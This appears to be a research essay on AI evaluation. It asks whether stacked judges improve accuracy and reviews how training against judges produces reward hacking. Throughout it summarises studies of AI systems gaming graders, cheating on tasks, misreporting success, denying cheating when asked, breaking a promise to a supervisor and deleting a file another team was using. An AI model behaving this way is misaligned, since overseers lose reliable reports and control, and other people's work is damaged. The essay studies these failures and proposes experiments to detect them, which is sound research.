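A larger panel of evaluators looks like a poor substitute for a researcher here. If each evaluator were right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would need 13 of them to reach 77%. If their errors were as closely correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes. The formula behind this limit doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote exactly.

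The benchmark's correct answers are themselves human verdicts, which the designers accepted without a further evaluator. One commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks where it disagreed with them. This is Chisholm's problem again, and here nobody has anything like an account balance to check the verdicts against.

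### An experiment that would separate levels from diversity

The existing experiments either vary only one of two factors, the number of levels or the diversity of the evaluators, or change both together. Wen and colleagues added levels, but when people judged people, each level also brought in new people. Hossain and colleagues varied the mixture of judges but kept them all on one level. To find out which factor matters, an experiment would have to vary the two separately.

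An experiment to test whether a further evaluator helps would need items with known answers that the evaluators could not look up, such as programs with planted faults, mixed with programs that a proof or long use had shown to be sound. Some items would go through one to four levels of evaluators that all use the same model. Others would go through the same number of levels, but with models from different developers, a mixture of strong and weak models, or people at some levels. The experiment would compare each arrangement with a vote among first-level judges that took the same amount of work. The most informative figure would be how often a new evaluator gives the right verdict when all the earlier ones were wrong.

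Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. Researchers would need over 1,000 items in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90.6% to 93.8%, the last step in the maths test. They might need fewer if the same items went through every arrangement.

If accuracy rose with each level even when every evaluator was a copy of one model, judging would be easier at higher levels, and the bank could improve reliability by adding levels. If accuracy rose only with diverse evaluators, the bank should spend the same money on one judge of a different kind, or on a test that none of its judges can run. If a vote did as well as any arrangement of levels, there would be little reason to have judges evaluate other judges.

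## Evidence on whether a stopping point survives being trained against

Most of the judges in those experiments graded work by models that had not been trained to win their approval. But developers often use a judge's verdicts as rewards, and rewarding a model for each accepted program trains it to write programs that the judge will accept. The philosophers' regress has no counterpart to this, because Roxanne's tank does not change to make her fuel gauge read "full", however often she reads it.

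### One accepted answer in six

Suppose a model attempts a hard programming task many times, and a judge accepts or rejects each attempt:

| Attempt | Verdict | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 5% |
| Wrong | Accepted | 1% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 94% |

The judge classifies 99% of the attempts correctly, but one in six of the programs it accepts is wrong, because nearly all its correct verdicts are rejections.

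Suppose a developer uses these verdicts for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If training reinforces all accepted attempts equally until the model stops producing rejected ones, the model will write one wrong program for every five right ones, and the judge will accept them all. The judge's accuracy will have fallen from 99% to 83%, even though the judge has not changed.

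Training may not strengthen the right and wrong programs that a judge accepts equally. If about one accepted program in six is wrong at first, and the ratio of wrong programs to right ones grows by 10% each round, the two will be about equally common after 17 rounds. If the ratio of right to wrong grows by 10% instead, only about one accepted program in 26 will be wrong by then. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to the effect of training against it. The share of accepted work that is wrong matters more, as does whether the model finds it easier to learn the task or to learn what the judge accepts.

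On harder tasks, a larger share of the accepted programs is wrong before training begins. If the model gets only 0.5% of its attempts right and the judge still wrongly accepts 1%, two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong.

Pass rates on real checks can badly overstate what models can do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited each attempt. On average the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so the models honestly solved only 26.1% of the tasks. Earlier audits of this kind of work had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. The experiment did not train the models, so it does not show what happens when developers reward passes.

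### A flawed judge helps at first

To measure the effect of training against a judge, researchers need a better standard than the judge, and they have to keep it out of the training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) created one artificially in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers for a high score from an imitator and tracked both scores. The imitator's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and later fell.

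One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep whichever the imitator scored highest. The true score then roughly followed the curve

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the imitator. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the whole improvement has gone.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the "truth" was another model's scores, but the experiment is still a useful template. Moderate optimisation against a flawed judge improved the answers, which is a less gloomy result than people sometimes suggest. But a developer who kept optimising would have lost the improvement without noticing, because outside such an experiment the imitator's score is usually the only one available.

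### Models that side with the grader

A model could also learn something more general than one judge's weaknesses, namely to work out what its grader wants and supply it. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two:

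1. They pick a choice with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code.
2. They generate thousands of fictional documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones.
3. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare how often each uses double quotes.

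If each copy follows its grader's supposed preference, the model is reward-seeking to that extent. Habit can't explain the difference, because both copies started with the same habits. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please different groups: graders, users and the developer's leaders. The method mostly identified which group each model was trained to please, although on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader.

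They then applied it to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the documents set users against leaders or the law, behaviour changed much less over the run.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

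| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty and leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because a developer who tested the late checkpoint while it believed that graders reward honesty would have found it more honest than the early one.

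How far this generalises is unclear. The rise was pronounced on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the other two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues' results also varied between models. In versions of two open models trained with rewards for cheating, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

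### Why variety may not help

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a simple mathematical model, explains why training a model on many kinds of task with many judges could backfire as a remedy for its having learned one judge's quirks. A model can earn rewards by learning a separate skill for each task or by reasoning about what the grader will score highly. Reasoning about the grader is useful on almost every task, so practice on one task can strengthen it on all the others. With enough different tasks, it can become the model's main approach, even if it was very rare at first.

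This conclusion assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average, and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as the separate skills do. The essay warns against taking the details seriously. A model can also learn to do what earns rewards without representing the idea of a reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, examines the broader question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It presents a formal, quantitative framework for training pressures and tests it on actual training runs. Such measurements could eventually show whether the essay's hypothesis about variety is right. If it is, varied training might protect the bank from a model that has learned one reviewer's taste, but might encourage one that looks for every reviewer's taste.

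### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent, asked to free space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

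Cheating rates for 20 models vary widely. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use a great deal of reinforcement learning, so such training evidently doesn't make frequent cheating unavoidable. But the tracker compares finished models, so it can't show whether a low rate comes from better graders during training, later training against cheating, or an ability to recognise tests.

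As a rough comparison from ordinary use, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. That is a high rate for a bank that accepts a model's own report that the work is finished. Asking the model afterwards may not help either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. Rejecting a cheat may not contain it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

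### Reviewers who know the model is usually right

Human verdicts are the stopping point in several designs, and *Confirmation bias* shows how easily a model can influence them even without being trained to. In its first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned an early GPT model, and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time, and it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

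People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. Talking to the model typically multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. So they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but talking to the model still tended to make them more confident in its wrong answers.

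These reviewers were a weak filter. The model was wrong 192 times, and they ended up with the right answer in 72 of those cases, including 20 in which the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. If we count the other 120 as acceptances, a developer who trained on the accepted answers would be rewarding wrong ones about 20% of the time, compared with 25% if all the model's answers were rewarded.

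Some of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though the difference in overall accuracy (73% versus 69%) could be due to chance. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference. In a second experiment, people searched the internet to check a model's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. More time and research may therefore not give the bank the careful reviewer it wants.

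The participants were not experts, and the models are now very old. A newer model would be right more often, so deferring to it would be more accurate but also more tempting. *Confirmation bias* also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling these biases and correcting for them automatically. This could work well for a stable bias, such as a known preference for long answers. But someone has to know the right verdicts to estimate the bias, and training may lead the model to errors that were too rare to matter when the researchers made their estimate. So the correction would need updating during training,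 using new trusted verdicts.

People also reward things they believe will lead to what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's real goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. A reviewer who wants sound programs may reward thorough comments because she thinks they help. The model can then add more comments without making the program any sounder.

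### How the stopping points compare

A proof checker should hold up best against training, because persuasive wording and good formatting don't affect whether a step follows from the rules. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning with Lean as the judge, and in 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had translated those problems into Lean by hand, so the system could not choose an easier statement. Where a model writes its own statements, training could favour mis-stated theorems that are easy to prove. It could also favour proofs that exploit bugs in the checker, and AI-assisted searches have already found several in Lean's kernel. To find out how serious these problems are, researchers could take the proofs that one kernel accepts over a long training run and check them with separately written kernels. They could also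 have experts compare a sample of early and late statements with what people had asked for.

Flattery rarely changes an outcome, but a developer still has to decide which outcomes to reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a test environment whose automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task, so the agent is rewarded for finishing even when people would have wanted it to stop. Similarly, a program trained to produce good balances this week might do so at the expense of something nobody measured. An experiment could test for this by rewarding one set of outcomes and tracking others, including some that appear months later, to see whether the two sets improve together or diverge as training continues.

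Agreement is more fragile under training. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites studies in which training on checkable answers made a model's single attempts right more often, but made it less likely that at least one of many attempts would be right. Such training may concentrate a model's attempts on fewer lines of reasoning. If so, ten matching answers from the trained model would be weaker evidence than ten from the original, just as witnesses who copied one source are weaker evidence than independent ones. If agreement is itself the reward, training directly reinforces it. To test this, researchers could train a model against a panel and measure, at several stages, how often the panel is unanimous and wrong on items with known answers.

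Adding a judge helps only if it is harder to satisfy with bad work than the judge below it. In Meta-Rewarding, the meta-judge drifted towards high scores within two rounds. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed outside standards by having a small model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and training it on the ratings. The 60 runs used the same starting model and prompts but ended up somewhat different from one another. In one, the model wrote that its own answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, but it illustrates how little direction self-approval provides. A fair test of meta-judges would train one model against a judge alone and another against the same judge with a meta-judge above it, then compare how much of the accepted work is wrong.

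To test human judgement, the bank could train a model on reviewers' verdicts about programs with faults known to researchers but not to the reviewers. If the share of accepted programs that were wrong stayed level during training for ten-line functions but rose for long programs, that would support treating human verdicts on short programs as a stopping point. If it rose for both, debate and decomposition would look much less reliable, because their leaf questions depend on these verdicts.

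### Using verdicts only to test

A developer could avoid the problem by training on signals that are easier to obtain and reserving its most trusted verdicts for testing. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Keeping verdicts out of training protects a human reviewer fairly well, because the model gets no practice at pleasing her. It is less useful to supporters of debate, who want to use the judge's verdict as a reward.

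However, using a test's verdict to decide which model to release still selects for whatever passes. Suppose a private test catches 90% of faulty models and passes every sound one, and a developer retrains from scratch until some version passes. If the developer's method produces a faulty model 20% of the time, the released version has a 2.4% chance of being faulty. If the method produces a faulty model 99% of the time, that chance is 91%. The bank should ask how many versions failed before one passed, and whether the developer trained the model to correct faults that the test had revealed, because the test's verdicts would then have influenced the training.

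Customers also select among agents. *Alignment by Socialization* notes that a customer gives the next job to the agent that completed the last one. A bank that never trains a model still rewards whatever satisfies its checks when it chooses which agents to keep.

Reward-seeking is harder to deal with, because a model that adapts to any grader can do well on a test that nobody trained it to pass. Evidence from inside the model may help. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Such a monitor might stop being useful if developers rewarded the model for not setting it off.

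To learn whether it can trust a private test's verdicts, the bank would need to have staff audit a random sample of real jobs and compare the model's error rate there with its error rate in the test. Suppose the model misreports its success in 0.5% of test runs. If auditors check 2,000 real reports and find about 10 false ones, the test is probably a fair guide to ordinary work. If they find 40, the bank should stop relying on the test, even if all the test's verdicts were correct.
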